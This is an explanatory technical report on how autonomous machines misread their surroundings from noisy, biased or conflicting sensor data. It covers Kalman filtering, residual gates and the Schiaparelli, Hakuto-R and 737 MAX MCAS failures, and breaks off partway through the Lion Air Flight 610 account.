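# How autonomous systems misread situations from imprecise or contradictory sensor data

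## How a machine turns readings into a judgement about its surroundings

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings and chooses its actions without step-by-step direction from a person. Self-driving cars and planetary landers fit this definition fully, while airliner flight computers, insulin pumps and power grid control software fit it in part. Each of these machines estimates the state of its surroundings from sensor readings, human input and data from other systems, then acts on that estimate. If the estimate is wrong, the machine can follow its program correctly and still brake hard on an empty motorway, or deliver insulin to someone whose blood sugar is already low.

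### From sensor to actuator

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026) divides an autonomous system's work into seeing, thinking and acting. A car driving behind a lorry, for example, sends a radar pulse forward and receives the echo after a time t of 734 billionths of a second. The pulse travels to the lorry and back at the speed of light, c, so the measured distance is ct/2, or 110 m. A timing error of 67 billionths of a second would shift this measurement by 10 m.

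The number then goes into sensor fusion, which combines readings from several sources into one estimate. Radar measures distance well but sideways position less well, and a camera does the reverse, so together they locate the lorry better than either alone. Fusion produces the state estimate, which is the system's current best guess of quantities it cannot observe directly, here the lorry's position and speed, with a measure of how uncertain that guess is. The system then classifies the situation, for example by judging whether the echo comes from a moving lorry, a parked one or a sign above the road. Some designs wait until this stage to combine the sensors' outputs. According to the survey *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (2026), a vehicle can classify the situation separately from each sensor's data and then merge the results by voting, by weighting or by Bayesian inference, which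 updates a probability as evidence comes in.

In the last steps, the software decides whether to hold speed, slow down or brake, and an actuator (the motor or valve that presses the brake pads) carries out the decision. Many robots decide using a behaviour tree, a branching list of conditions and actions that the software runs through repeatedly, with fallback branches for when an action fails. A condition such as "is the vehicle ahead nearer than 60 m?" returns only yes or no, so any uncertainty the earlier steps computed is lost unless the designer wrote a condition for it. *Adaptation Needs in Robotic Systems* (Rostamnia, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 studies of behaviour trees and found the classic form insufficient where a robot must reason under uncertainty.

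These steps run at the same time but at different rates. In the textbook's example of a small drone, the inertial sensors deliver up to 1,000 readings a second, while the flight controller runs 200 times a second, object detection 30 times, the route planner 10 times and the three-dimensional map twice, so the planner may be using a map that is half a second old. Newer systems train a single neural network to turn camera images into driving commands, which makes the intermediate steps hard to inspect, though Gammelli and colleagues argue that the machine still has to perform each of them somehow.

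### Ways a reading can be wrong

Error is the measured value minus the true one. Part of it is noise, which varies at random from one reading to the next, and part is bias, a constant offset often caused by poor calibration. Averaging repeated readings reduces the noise but not the bias. A radar that gives 110.0, 110.1 and 109.9 m for an object at 100 m is precise, because its readings agree closely, but inaccurate, because they are all about 10 m too high.

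Drift is error that builds up over time. An inertial measurement unit, the sensor package that tracks a vehicle's own motion, works out its orientation by adding up rotation rates from a gyroscope. It then uses that orientation to subtract gravity from the measured acceleration. If the gyroscope has drifted slightly, the unit subtracts gravity in slightly the wrong direction, which leaves a false acceleration. Adding up that acceleration over time gives a false velocity, and adding up the velocity gives a false position. Only an outside reference, such as a satellite position fix, corrects the position.

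Saturation occurs when the true quantity lies beyond what the sensor can measure and the output sticks at its limit. Readings can also fail at the near end of the range, as when an optical rangefinder gives spurious values for objects closer than its minimum distance. A delayed reading was correct when it was taken but is out of date when it arrives. Gammelli and colleagues describe a radar packet measured at 1.000 seconds that arrives at 1.030. Software that applies it at the arrival time puts the object where it was 30 milliseconds earlier, an error of almost a metre at motorway speed. Dropout means that no reading arrives. The system can carry on from its last estimate for a while, with growing uncertainty, provided that it detects the gap and does not treat a repeated old value as new. In forgery, or spoofing, someone deliberately supplies a false signal that looks real. Jamming drowns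 out the true signal and so causes dropout instead.

In the field, these types of error often occur together. A sonar in a laboratory may show only small, symmetrical noise from its timing circuit. Among surfaces that bounce the sound around before it returns, the same device overestimates distances, so its errors fall mostly on one side of zero. Engineers usually model sensor error as a bell curve centred on zero anyway, because this keeps the mathematics manageable. The Kalman filter, published by the engineer Rudolf Kalman in 1960 and still a standard way to compute a state estimate, makes this assumption.

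### The Kalman update in one dimension

Before the radar echo arrives, the car already has an expectation. From the lorry's last estimated position and speed it predicts a distance of 100 m. The prediction has a variance of 4. Variance is the average squared error, so its square root, 2 m, is the typical size of the error. The radar reading is 110 m with a variance of 16, a typical error of 4 m. The filter then takes four steps:

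- The residual, the difference between the reading and its predicted value, is 110 − 100 = 10 m.
- The gain is the prediction's variance divided by the sum of the two variances: 4 / (4 + 16) = 0.2.
- The new estimate is the prediction plus the gain times the residual: 100 + 0.2 × 10 = 102 m.
- The new variance is (1 − 0.2) × 4 = 3.2, a typical error of about 1.8 m.

The gain is the share of the residual added to the estimate, and it is larger for more precise sensors. If the two variances are correct and the errors are independent and follow bell curves, no other way of combining the numbers gives a more accurate estimate on average.

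The last step, however, does not use the reading itself. The variance would have been 3.2 whether the reading was 101 m or 500 m. The filter computes its confidence entirely from variances that an engineer chose or a program estimated beforehand, and none of the four steps will reveal whether those are wrong. The table works through two mistakes using the same prediction and reading.

| Situation | Gain | Estimate | Typical error the filter computes | Real typical error |
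|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both variances correct | 0.2 | 102 m | 1.8 m | 1.8 m |
| Reading's variance set to 1, really 16 | 0.8 | 108 m | 0.9 m | 3.2 m |
| Prediction's variance set to 4, really 100 | 0.2 | 102 m | 1.8 m | 8.0 m |

In the middle row, the car would have done better to ignore its radar, because the prediction alone had a typical error of 2 m. In the bottom row, the correct gain would have been 0.86 and the estimate 108.6 m, so the filter relies too heavily on a poor prediction and discards most of the evidence against it.

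*Credible Uncertainty Quantification under Noise and System Model Mismatch* (2025) treats bias separately from a wrongly scaled variance, because the mean squared error of an estimate is its variance plus the square of its bias, and the filter reports only the variance. Suppose the lorry stays exactly 100 m ahead and the radar reads 10 m too far every time. After twelve such readings the estimate is 107.5 m, which is 7.5 m too far, but the added data have shrunk the computed typical error to 1 m. One remedy is to have the filter estimate the bias as another unknown, which requires a second source for comparison.

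Wrong variances are common in practice. Osterburg, Schütte and Bertram (2026), in *CANMOT*, tested Kalman-based trackers, the programs that follow surrounding cars and pedestrians, on nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. They divided each squared error by the variance the tracker had computed for it. For the nine quantities they checked, the results should average 9 if the variances are correct. Their best version averaged 20.4. A version whose variances they had tuned purely for tracking performance averaged 2,092, and 94 percent of its errors exceeded a limit that only 5 percent should exceed. The two versions scored almost the same on the benchmark's main tracking measure, at 73.5 and 73.8, so an engineer tuning for that score would have little reason to notice a hundredfold difference in how badly the tracker understates its own error. Osterburg and colleagues call their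 significance test exploratory because the samples are not independent, but a gap this large hardly depends on the test. They also point out that overstated uncertainty makes a car needlessly cautious, while understated uncertainty can make it unsafe.

A car on the road cannot run this check because it has no true positions to compare with. It must rely on its residuals, which can mislead. In a simulation of drone tracking, *5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals* (2026) reports a residual statistic of 0.55 where 3 would be normal, which suggests a filter that is too cautious. But when measured against the drone's true path, the same filter was badly overconfident, with an error statistic of 23.29 where 4 would be normal. Rescaling the sensor variance could not fix both figures, because correcting one pushes the other further off. The causes were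 occasional very large errors in direction and errors linked across axes that the model treated as separate.

The Kalman filter is known to handle occasional large sensor errors poorly. *A Normal Variance Mixture Model for Robust Kalman Filtering* (2025) compared several filters and found that the standard Kalman filter performed as well as theoretically possible when the noise followed a bell curve, but when the data contained outliers, its errors were too large to fit on the plots.

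### When sources contradict each other

Imprecise data widen the uncertainty, and the Kalman update handles them well if the variances are right, but it handles contradictory data badly. Suppose a camera puts the nearest obstacle at 100 m and the radar puts it at 140 m, each with a variance of 4 m². The update returns 120 m with a variance of 2 m². Neither sensor detected anything at 120 m, but the fused estimate has less uncertainty than either reading. Two such sensors should typically differ by less than 3 m. A gap of 40 m means one of them is far less accurate than its variance implies, or they have detected different objects. The system then has to choose which source to use, because averaging them would be a mistake.

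The machine can apply a plausibility check, which rejects a reading too far from a limit, a prediction or another reading. It can also take a vote if it has three or more sensors for the same quantity, or use a fallback, such as stopping or handing over to a person. A more gradual method keeps a running score for each source. In the driving system described in *Information Coordination as a Bridge* (2026), a source gets 1 for a reading that passes a residual check, 0.5 for a suspicious one and 0 for a vetoed one, and a moving average of these scores becomes part of its weight in later fusion. This works well when a sensor is failing, but the system computes the residuals from its own current estimate, so if that estimate is wrong, the one sensor that is right gets the low scores.

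Knowledge of the physical world can sometimes settle how to interpret sensor readings. The *Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), from the US standards institute NIST, gives the example of a building whose fire alarm can also use the heating system's temperature sensors. Smoke together with heat confirms a fire, while smoke at normal temperature suggests a possible false alarm. This rule is sensible but can fail, because a smouldering fire can produce plenty of smoke before the room warms up. Two working sensors can disagree because they measure different things, in which case the error is in the rule that compares them.

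Agreement between sensors can also be misleading. Redundancy, measuring the same quantity with more than one sensor, protects against a fault in one of them only if the sensors fail independently. In a common-cause failure, several go wrong together, as when fog obscures the view of two cameras or two programs process the same faulty image. If two estimates of 110 m, each with a variance of 16, come from the same data, ordinary fusion halves the variance to 8 even though the second estimate adds no information. Covariance intersection, a more conservative rule, leaves the variance at 16 because it does not require the sources to be independent, but it loses some precision when they are.

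Many vehicles also have sensors that cover different regions, with lidar (which measures distance with lasers) detecting nearby shapes and radar detecting distant motion. Where only one sensor reaches, the system has no second reading that could contradict a wrong one.

### False alarms and misses

However good its estimate, the system must eventually decide whether to act. A false alarm means acting on a hazard that isn't there, and a miss means failing to act on one that is. Suppose a detector gives each stretch of road a score, and the car brakes when the score exceeds a threshold. Empty road averages 0 and a real obstacle averages 2, both with a typical scatter of 1. In heavy rain, the obstacle's average falls to 1.

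| Threshold | False alarms | Misses, clear weather | Misses, heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% | 16% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 50% |
| 2 | 2% | 50% | 84% |

Moving the detection threshold reduces one type of error, false alarms or missed objects, but increases the other. To reduce both, the designer needs a better sensor, an additional sensor, or more readings over time. Rain worsens this trade-off at every threshold, and tests on dry roads will not reveal the effect.

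The threshold should depend on how harmful each mistake is. If p is the probability that the obstacle is real, the expected harm is (1 − p) times the harm of a false alarm if the car brakes, and p times the harm of a miss if it carries on. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the car should brake whenever p exceeds 1 percent. This calculation needs an accurate p, which comes from the state estimate. An estimate of 102 m with a typical error of 1.8 m implies a chance of about 1 percent that the object is nearer than 98 m. If the filter is overconfident and the typical error is really 8 m, the chance is about 31 percent, and the filter has in effect changed the threshold the designers chose.

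Because obstacles are rare, designers tend to accept more missed detections to reduce false alarms. If one stretch of road in a thousand holds an obstacle, the middle setting in the table produces nearly 190 false alarms for every real detection, far more than passengers would tolerate. So engineers raise the threshold, or require an object to persist over several camera frames before the car reacts. Waiting for more frames delays the reaction. Ten frames at 30 a second take a third of a second, in which a car at 108 km/h travels 10 m.

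### Accuracy, data integrity and authenticity

Accuracy, integrity and authenticity are easy to confuse because people call data with any of these properties "reliable". Accuracy is how close a reading is to the true value. Integrity is the assurance that nothing has corrupted or altered the data between source and use, though the word has a different, broader meaning in satellite navigation. Authenticity is the assurance that the data come from their stated source.

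A radar that reads 110 m for a lorry 100 m away can send its reading with a checksum, a number computed from the message that no longer matches if a digit changes on the way, and a digital signature that only this radar could have made. The message passes both checks, but the distance is still 10 m wrong. An impostor who happens to send "100 m" delivers an accurate reading that isn't authentic. Cryptography protects the message only after the sensor creates it. If a forger beams a false radio signal at the sensor's antenna, the sensor signs the resulting false measurement as usual.

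The NIST framework describes a chain of trust, in which a system validates every component of its hardware and software from the bottom up. This can establish that genuine devices are running genuine programs, but the system must use residuals, plausibility checks and other sensors to judge whether the resulting number is true.

### Component faults and systems that perceive too little

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers road vehicle hazards in separate standards, according to their cause. ISO 26262, on functional safety, covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken wire, a failed chip or a programming error. ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards that arise even when every part works as designed. The standard's introduction lists causes including a function's inability to perceive the environment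 correctly and a lack of robustness to changes in sensor input or to the rules used for fusion (ISO, 2022).

The standard gives the example of an automatic emergency brake that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a motorway, even though nothing is broken. The system classifies poorly, which ISO calls a performance insufficiency, and the particular circumstances of that sign on that road are the triggering condition that exposed it. Weather creates many other triggering conditions. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) mentions lidar that struggles to detect objects through heavy rain and cameras that overexpose in sun glare.

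ISO concedes that the insufficiencies that make a car brake for signs could be interpreted as systematic faults, but it covers them in a separate standard because they call for different methods. Under ISO 26262, engineers assume that the intended function is safe and look for departures from it. They analyse how a component can break, then add diagnostics or a spare. These methods don't help when a camera faces the low sun, because the camera passes its diagnostics and an identical spare beside it faces the same sun. For such hazards, engineers have to search for situations instead, through scenario analysis, simulation, long road tests and monitoring after sale, knowing that they will miss some triggering conditions. ISO covers attacks in a third standard, ISO/SAE 21434, so a wrong distance reading can fall under any of the three, depending on whether a cracked circuit, spray from a lorry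 or a forged signal caused it.

Both standards are due to change. The catalogue entry for ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) still shows the first edition, from June 2022, as "to be revised". The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 is still the published one, and the British Standards Institution lists its vocabulary part, ISO's *Road vehicles. Functional safety* (2018), as current and under review. A twelve-week ballot on a draft of the next edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026) opened on 14 October 2026, and the draft of the guidelines, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2026), reached the same stage that day. The Part 8 draft keeps the scopes of the two standards separate and "does not address the nominal performance of E/E [electrical and electronic] systems".

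## Schiaparelli and Hakuto-R: landers that misjudged their altitude

The European Mars lander Schiaparelli crashed in October 2016, and the Japanese Moon lander Hakuto-R Mission 1 crashed in April 2023. Both had working altitude sensors, yet each computer calculated that its lander was at or below ground level while it was still kilometres up. Each computer had detected that its data sources disagreed. Schiaparelli's software used the suspect altimeter anyway, while Hakuto-R's ignored its altimeter. Engineers had chosen both responses in advance to cope with a faulty altimeter.

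### Schiaparelli: a correct distance and a wrong angle

Schiaparelli was a test vehicle for ExoMars, a joint programme of the European Space Agency (ESA) and its Russian counterpart, Roscosmos. Its radar measured the distance to the ground along the lander's axis. When the lander hung at an angle, that distance was longer than its height, so the software used the lander's orientation to calculate its height. The software tracked the orientation with the gyroscopes in the inertial measurement unit, starting from a Sun sensor reading taken before the lander entered the atmosphere.

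*ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) reports the ESA inquiry board's findings on Schiaparelli. The parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound, and the lander began to swing beneath it about two and a half times a second. It briefly swung faster than its gyroscope could measure, and the inertial unit flagged its output as saturated. While the flag was set, the navigation software assumed that the lander was turning steadily at the gyroscope's maximum rate. The lander was actually swinging back and forth, so its true rotations largely cancelled out while the computed ones accumulated. The software's estimate of the lander's orientation ended up about 165 degrees off, or nearly upside down.

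The size of this error depended on how long the flag stayed set. Engineers believed that it lasted 15 milliseconds. At 150 degrees a second, a rate seen in preflight simulations, the error would grow by about 2 degrees in 15 milliseconds and would take just over a second to reach 165 degrees. Tolker-Nielsen concludes that Schiaparelli would probably have landed safely if the flag had lasted 15 milliseconds.

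The swinging soon died down to less than 3 degrees, and the lander descended normally under its parachute. The radar came on 56 seconds after the parachute opened and gave sound distances from the start. To obtain the altitude, the software multiplied the distance by the cosine of the lander's angle from the vertical:

- At the real angle of 3 degrees or less, the cosine is almost exactly 1, so a distance of 3,700 m means an altitude of about 3,700 m.
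- At 165 degrees the cosine is −0.966, so the same distance gives an altitude of about −3,570 m.

The software had no rule against a negative altitude.

### Why the failed check did not stop the landing sequence

Schiaparelli's software had a consistency check that compared changes in speed and altitude from the inertial unit with those from the radar. The two disagreed for more than five seconds, then a timer ran out and the software used the radar data anyway. The designers had assumed that any disagreement would come from a radar fault. Since the lander could not land without radar, they reasoned that after a short wait, doubtful radar data was better than none. They had not planned for a wrong orientation estimate. The radar was correct, but the software combined its distances with the wrong orientation estimate.

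Three seconds later the software released the parachute and rear shell because the computed altitude was below the limit for doing so. The thrusters fired two seconds after that. The rule for switching them off used the lander's energy per kilogram, which is gravity times altitude plus half the square of the speed. A low, slow lander has little energy, so a small total normally means it is about to touch down. With Mars's gravity of 3.7 m/s² and a computed altitude of −3,570 m, the altitude term was about −13,200 joules per kilogram, and even a speed of 100 m/s would add only 5,000. The total was far below the threshold, so the software cut the thrusters after 3 seconds, the earliest its control logic allowed. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* gives the planned burn as 30 seconds. Schiaparelli fell from about 3.7 km and hit the ground about 34 seconds later at about 150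 m/s.

The radar echoes contradicted the computed orientation, since an upside-down lander would have pointed its radar at the sky. The inquiry board thought a landing was potentially still possible at that stage, because the software could have used the radar to work out the lander's tilt. That would have required a backup mode, which the project had not designed.

Some of the causes dated from years before the crash. Engineers had tested the descent by Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a computer model many times with varied conditions, but their model left out the rapid changes in a parachute's area at supersonic speed. When specialists at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory ran a more detailed model after the crash, the swinging exceeded the gyroscope's limit in a significant number of runs. The project's engineers had expected gentler motion, so they did not treat saturation as a danger.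 Nobody recorded the flag's duration when accepting the inertial unit from its supplier, and nobody tested the unit in saturation after delivery. The laboratory test bench could not have exposed the problem because it could not feed motion into the unit. The project had also given up redundant electronics for lack of money, and pressure to meet the launch date encouraged shortcuts in the design of fault detection. Jan Woerner, then ESA's director general, said that without the saturation ESA would probably never have found the other weak spots.

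### Hakuto-R: a correct sensor shut out

The Tokyo company ispace built Hakuto-R Mission 1 to carry customers' equipment to the Moon. The lander estimated its altitude from an inertial unit and corrected the estimate with a laser rangefinder. According to SpaceNews's report on the company's crash briefing, the estimate and the rangefinder's reading converged early in the descent. Then the lander crossed the rim of Atlas Crater, where the ground drops by about 3 km, and the rangefinder's reading rose by the same amount.

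ispace (2023) concluded that the software had wrongly attributed this jump to a faulty sensor and had ignored the rangefinder from then on. Ryo Ujiie, the company's chief technology officer, explained that the engineers had included the filter "to make our control system more robust against a sensor hardware failure." Both sensors were working. A rangefinder measures the height above whatever lies directly below, while an inertial unit tracks the lander's own motion and cannot detect a cliff. Software can reconcile the two only if it has an accurate profile of the ground along the route.

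The lander then carried out its landing sequence almost perfectly, but about 5 km above the surface. It slowed to less than 1 m/s while upright and kept descending at roughly that speed. Covering the remaining 5 km would have taken well over an hour, but the fuel ran out first, and the lander fell and hit the surface at more than 100 m/s. The crater rim accounts for 3 km of the altitude error, and ispace did not explain the other 2 km in its announcement. Drift in the inertial estimate may have contributed, since nothing was correcting it any more.

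The filter made more sense for the landing site that ispace had first chosen, Lacus Somniorum, a plain with few craters. There, a sudden jump of 3 km would almost certainly have meant a broken rangefinder. ispace moved the landing to Atlas Crater after the February 2021 critical design review, the last major check of the design. Mehta reports in *Moon Monday #129* that the company settled on the final target only a month before the launch in December 2022. ispace had run many landing simulations, but said they did not adequately represent the terrain along the new route. Draper, an American engineering company, supplied the software, but ispace accepted the blame because it had set the requirements.

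A simulation had to include the ground under the whole approach and the rangefinder's response to it. Testing the target alone might not have been enough, because the problem arose at the rim, before the lander reached the target.

### How a residual gate locks out a good sensor

Engineers call this plausibility check a residual gate, or measurement editing. The NASA handbook *Navigation Filter Best Practices* (Carpenter and D'Souza, 2025) gives the usual form. For a single reading, the software divides the squared residual by the sum of the prediction's variance and the sensor's variance, and rejects the reading if the result exceeds a set limit. A limit of 9 corresponds to three standard deviations, or "three sigma", and rejects only about 3 good readings in 1,000 if errors follow a bell curve.

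Suppose the predicted altitude has a standard deviation of 50 m and the rangefinder one of 20 m (illustrative figures, not ispace's). The variances add up to 2,500 + 400 = 2,900 m², so the combined standard deviation is about 54 m. A gate of three standard deviations rejects any reading more than about 162 m from the prediction, and a jump of 3,000 m is well beyond that. Because the software discards the reading, the estimate stays uncorrected, so the next correct reading is also 3,000 m away and the software discards it too.

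The gate uses only the size of the residual, which is the same whether the ground has dropped or the sensor has failed. The table shows the altitude error in each case, with and without the gate. The calculation uses the Kalman update and, for simplicity, ignores the lander's motion between readings.

| Cause of the 3,000 m jump | Without a gate | With a gate |
|---|---|---|
| The ground drops and the rangefinder is right | Error falls to 414 m after one reading and 152 m after three | Error stays at 3,000 m |
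| The ground is flat and the rangefinder reads too high | Error grows to 2,586 m after one reading and 2,848 m after three | Error stays at zero |

A gate can reopen by itself, because the prediction becomes less certain while no readings come in. The prediction's standard deviation would have to grow from 50 m to about 1,000 m before the gate admitted a residual of 3,000 m. At 1 m per second, that would take about 16 minutes, which is usually longer than a lander can wait. If the software permanently marks the sensor as failed, the gate never reopens. Mehta presumes that Hakuto-R's software kept rejecting the readings because it had already classified the rangefinder as broken.

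The width of the gate also depends on how accurately the filter estimates its own error. If the filter underestimates that error, as the car trackers tested by Osterburg and colleagues did, the gate is too narrow and the filter rejects readings that could correct it. The extended Kalman filter is prone to this because it treats curved relationships, such as the one between an angle and an altitude, as straight lines over short distances, and its computed uncertainty can shrink faster than its real error. NASA's *Navigation Filter Design Best Practices* (2020) therefore recommends underweighting, which means deliberately giving measurements less influence while the estimate is still uncertain, so that the computed uncertainty does not shrink too soon.

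Late data can also trigger a gate. According to *Kalman Filtering with Uncertain and Asynchronous Measurement Epochs*, a delay during fast motion can make the software reject an accurate measurement, while repeatedly accepting late measurements can make the estimate drift from the truth.

Removing the gate altogether is not a good option. Carpenter and D'Souza consider it unnecessary in a linear filter but essential in an extended one, where a very large residual invalidates the straight-line approximation and can corrupt the whole estimate.

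### Ways to let a sensor back in

One remedy is for the software to accept a rejected sensor again if its readings stay consistent, for example after 20 rejected rangefinder readings in a row that agree with one another. Random glitches rarely agree, so this rule would still exclude most of them, and it would probably have saved Hakuto-R. But it could also readmit a sensor that is stuck or has a constant bias, because those readings agree with one another too. The software can catch a stuck rangefinder by checking whether its readings fall as fast as the lander descends, but this check would miss a constant bias.

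Schiaparelli's five-second timer was a crude version of the same remedy. It readmitted an accurate sensor, but the lander still crashed because the error was in its orientation estimate. Persistent disagreement is good evidence that something other than noise is wrong, but it does not identify the faulty source. A safer design would reconsider every part of the estimate, including the parts the designers consider reliable.

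NASA advises designers to provide a way to reset the filter's uncertainty without changing its current estimate. This immediately reopens the gate, but makes the lander depend on the next reading. With the standard deviation reset to 1,000 m in the example above, the filter would move more than 99.9 percent of the way to the next rangefinder reading, even if that reading were wrong.

Operators can also overrule the gate. Carpenter and D'Souza recommend a command with three settings for each type of measurement: use it if it passes the test, always reject it, or always use it. ispace kept contact with Hakuto-R until the impact, and a radio signal reaches the Moon in just over a second. Such a command could therefore in principle have saved the lander if someone had recognised the error before the fuel ran out. Operators could not intervene like this on Mars, because a signal takes minutes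 to arrive and Schiaparelli's entire descent lasted about six minutes.

A more experimental approach treats a lasting mismatch as a warning in itself. *Co-State Based Data Fusion and Risk Aware Filtering for Spacecraft Navigation* (2026) describes a method that adds up violations of the expected relation between the measurements and the lander's motion, and converts them into a probability of danger. On recorded data from one failed and one successful lunar descent, it gave an early warning for the failed one without training on labelled failures. Two descents are too few to show how often the method would raise a false alarm, and the lander would still need a safe way to respond to a warning.

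Checking against physical limits is simpler. After the Schiaparelli crash, the inquiry board recommended that the software reject a negative altitude, a downward acceleration greater than gravity, and a change in altitude from 3.7 km to below ground within one second. It also recommended checking the lander's orientation and comparing the descent with the timeline planned before launch. Several of these checks would each have exposed Schiaparelli's error.

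Some of these limits would have done harm on Hakuto-R, however. A limit on sudden changes in altitude would have rejected the correct reading, as the residual gate did, because height above the ground really can change by kilometres in a short time when a lander crosses a cliff. A check for negative altitude would not have helped, since the wrong estimate was zero, which a lander is supposed to reach. A time limit would have been more useful, because a lander that has had an estimated altitude of zero for a minute, while still sinking with its engine running, has evidently not landed. Each limit depends on an assumption about the terrain or the flight, and engineers have to revisit those assumptions when the mission changes.

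When two sensors disagree, a third source can help determine which is wrong, as majority voting does in aircraft. For landers, the usual candidate is terrain-relative navigation, in which software matches camera images of the ground to a map. This would have given Hakuto-R its position over the crater and, from that, the height of the ground below.

But the new source usually has its own gate. The system described in *Deep Learning-Based Lunar Crater Terrain Relative Navigation* (2026) predicts where known craters should appear in the camera image and rejects matches too far from the prediction. If the position estimate is badly wrong, the predictions are wrong too, and the gate may reject correct matches. To correct such an estimate, the system therefore needs a way to find the lander's position from the image alone.

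### Altimeter trouble on later Moon landings

Later landers have mostly had missing or noisy altitude readings, rather than good readings that the software rejected. The American company Intuitive Machines has had this problem twice. Its first lander, IM-1, came down too fast in February 2024 because its laser altimeter did not work properly, and it broke a leg and tipped over. Its second, IM-2, landed on its side near the lunar south pole in March 2025 and worked for only about 12 hours.

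SpacePolicyOnline's *IM-2's Imperfect Landing Due to Altimeter Interference, South Pole Lighting Conditions* (2025) reports the company's explanation. Noise and distortion affected the laser altimeter. Long shadows and low sunlight made the lander's crater-recognition camera system less precise, and its reference images, taken from an orbit 100 km up, did not show accurately how the craters would look from lower down. Both kinds of sensor were therefore impaired at the same time, for unrelated reasons. For IM-3, the company plans several altimeters of different types, a speed sensor that does not depend on lighting, and a larger crater database.

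ispace's second lander, Resilience, crashed on 6 June 2025. ispace (2025) traced the crash to the rangefinder's hardware, which delivered valid readings too late for the lander to slow down. The company ruled out a wrongly mounted sensor and an abnormal orientation, and thought it likely that the rangefinder had deteriorated in flight or had never performed as well as expected. Mehta (2025), in *Moon Monday #228*, puts the first correct readings at about 1 km above the surface. The last data arrived at an altitude of 193 m and a speed of 42 m/s, according to Payload's *ispace blames faulty hardware for failed lunar landing*. To stop within that distance, the lander would have had to slow by about 4.6 m/s every second, on top of holding up its own weight.

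The company said its software fixes after Mission 1 worked, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace's Mission 2* (2025). They may have worked, but the flight was a weak test of the rejection rule because Resilience was heading for a lava plain, and for most of the descent the rangefinder supplied no valid readings that the software could wrongly reject.

Resilience used a different rangefinder model than the Mission 1 lander because the supplier had discontinued the old one. ispace had tested its landing sensors at several sites on Earth, but Mehta thinks it probably did not test the new rangefinder in space before the descent. India's space agency had done so with the sensors of its successful lander Chandrayaan-3. A test in space would have given operators a chance to find a workaround, though Mehta concedes that Resilience's orbit, at about 100 km, may have been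 too high for one and that a lower orbit may have been too risky.

ispace estimated that reselecting its landing sensors and expanding its tests would add up to 1.5 billion yen, about $10 million, to the cost of its next two missions. It also commissioned an outside review, whose members included D'Souza, the co-editor of NASA's handbook. ispace's *External Review Task Force Delivers Report Following Conclusion of HAKUTO-R Mission 2* (2026) lists seven recommendations. They include terrain-relative navigation, more resources for testing, a better process for choosing suppliers, and better design and validation of the functions that detect a fault, isolate it and recover from it. The reviewers looked beyond the broken rangefinder because a lander's fate also depends on what its software does without one. ispace has said that it will install a terrain-relative system and put testing and flight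 operations under a single unit.

None of these changes has been tested on the Moon yet. NASA's programme for buying deliveries from commercial landers has flown four missions so far, and only Firefly's Blue Ghost 1, in March 2025, was fully successful, according to Foust (2026), in *Dodging bullets and firing blanks*. By late October 2026 none of the four American robotic landers scheduled for the year had launched. IM-3 had slipped to 2027, and China had postponed its Chang'e-7 lander until at least 2027. Griffin-1 was the last American lander that could still have launched in 2026, but 方 (2026), in *美民間登月任務Griffin-1將啟動 載運數十年來首台美國月球車*, reported on 5 December that its launch was now due in January. It is due to land at Mons Mouton, in the south polar region where low sunlight hampered IM-2's camera.

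## Airliners: wrong angle-of-attack readings with one, two and three sensors

Schiaparelli and Hakuto-R each relied on a single altimeter, whereas airliners carry two or three sensors for the quantities their flight computers depend on most, including angle of attack. Even so, wrong angle-of-attack readings have several times made airliners dive without any command from the pilots.

The angle of attack is the angle at which the oncoming air meets the wing. It differs from pitch, the angle between the nose and the horizon. An aircraft that sinks fast with its nose level meets the air from below, so its pitch is zero but its angle of attack is high. A larger angle of attack gives more lift up to a critical value. Beyond that value the wing stalls, meaning the air stops following its upper surface and lift drops. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose. The angle of attack is measured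 by a small vane on the side of the fuselage that turns to line up with the airflow.

Because a stall can destroy an aircraft, many flight computers lower the nose automatically when the measured angle of attack is too high. A falsely high reading therefore makes the computer push an aircraft that is flying normally towards the ground (a false alarm), while a falsely low one leaves the protection off as the aircraft stalls (a miss).

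### One vane: the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than its predecessor and mounted them higher and further forward. In tight turns and close to a stall, the new engines made the control column easier to pull back than regulations allow. To correct this, Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). When a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down, which made the column feel heavier. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2022), the stabiliser moved at 0.27 degrees a second and by up to 2.5 degrees per command, so a full command took about nine seconds. MCAS acted on the reading from only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack vanes.

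On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Bali replaced the left angle-of-attack vane of a Lion Air 737 MAX. A repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement, which read 21 degrees too high, and nobody noticed the error during installation. The next morning the aircraft left Jakarta as Flight 610 with 189 people on board. At one point the flight recorder stored 18 degrees from the left vane and −3 degrees from the right. As soon as the nose wheel left the runway, the captain's control column began to shake to warn of a stall. The computers also use the angle of attack to correct airspeed and altitude, so the crew saw warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit, but no warning about the vane.

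MCAS started once the flaps were up. The pilots could interrupt it and tilt the stabiliser back with the electric trim switch on the control wheel. But releasing the switch reset MCAS, which began a new nose-down command five seconds later if the reading was still high. Each command added to the stabiliser's existing position, however far it had already moved. The recorder shows that the captain stopped trimming at 06:25:55 local time and MCAS started again at 06:26:00. He trimmed once more until 06:26:12, and MCAS started again at 06:26:17.

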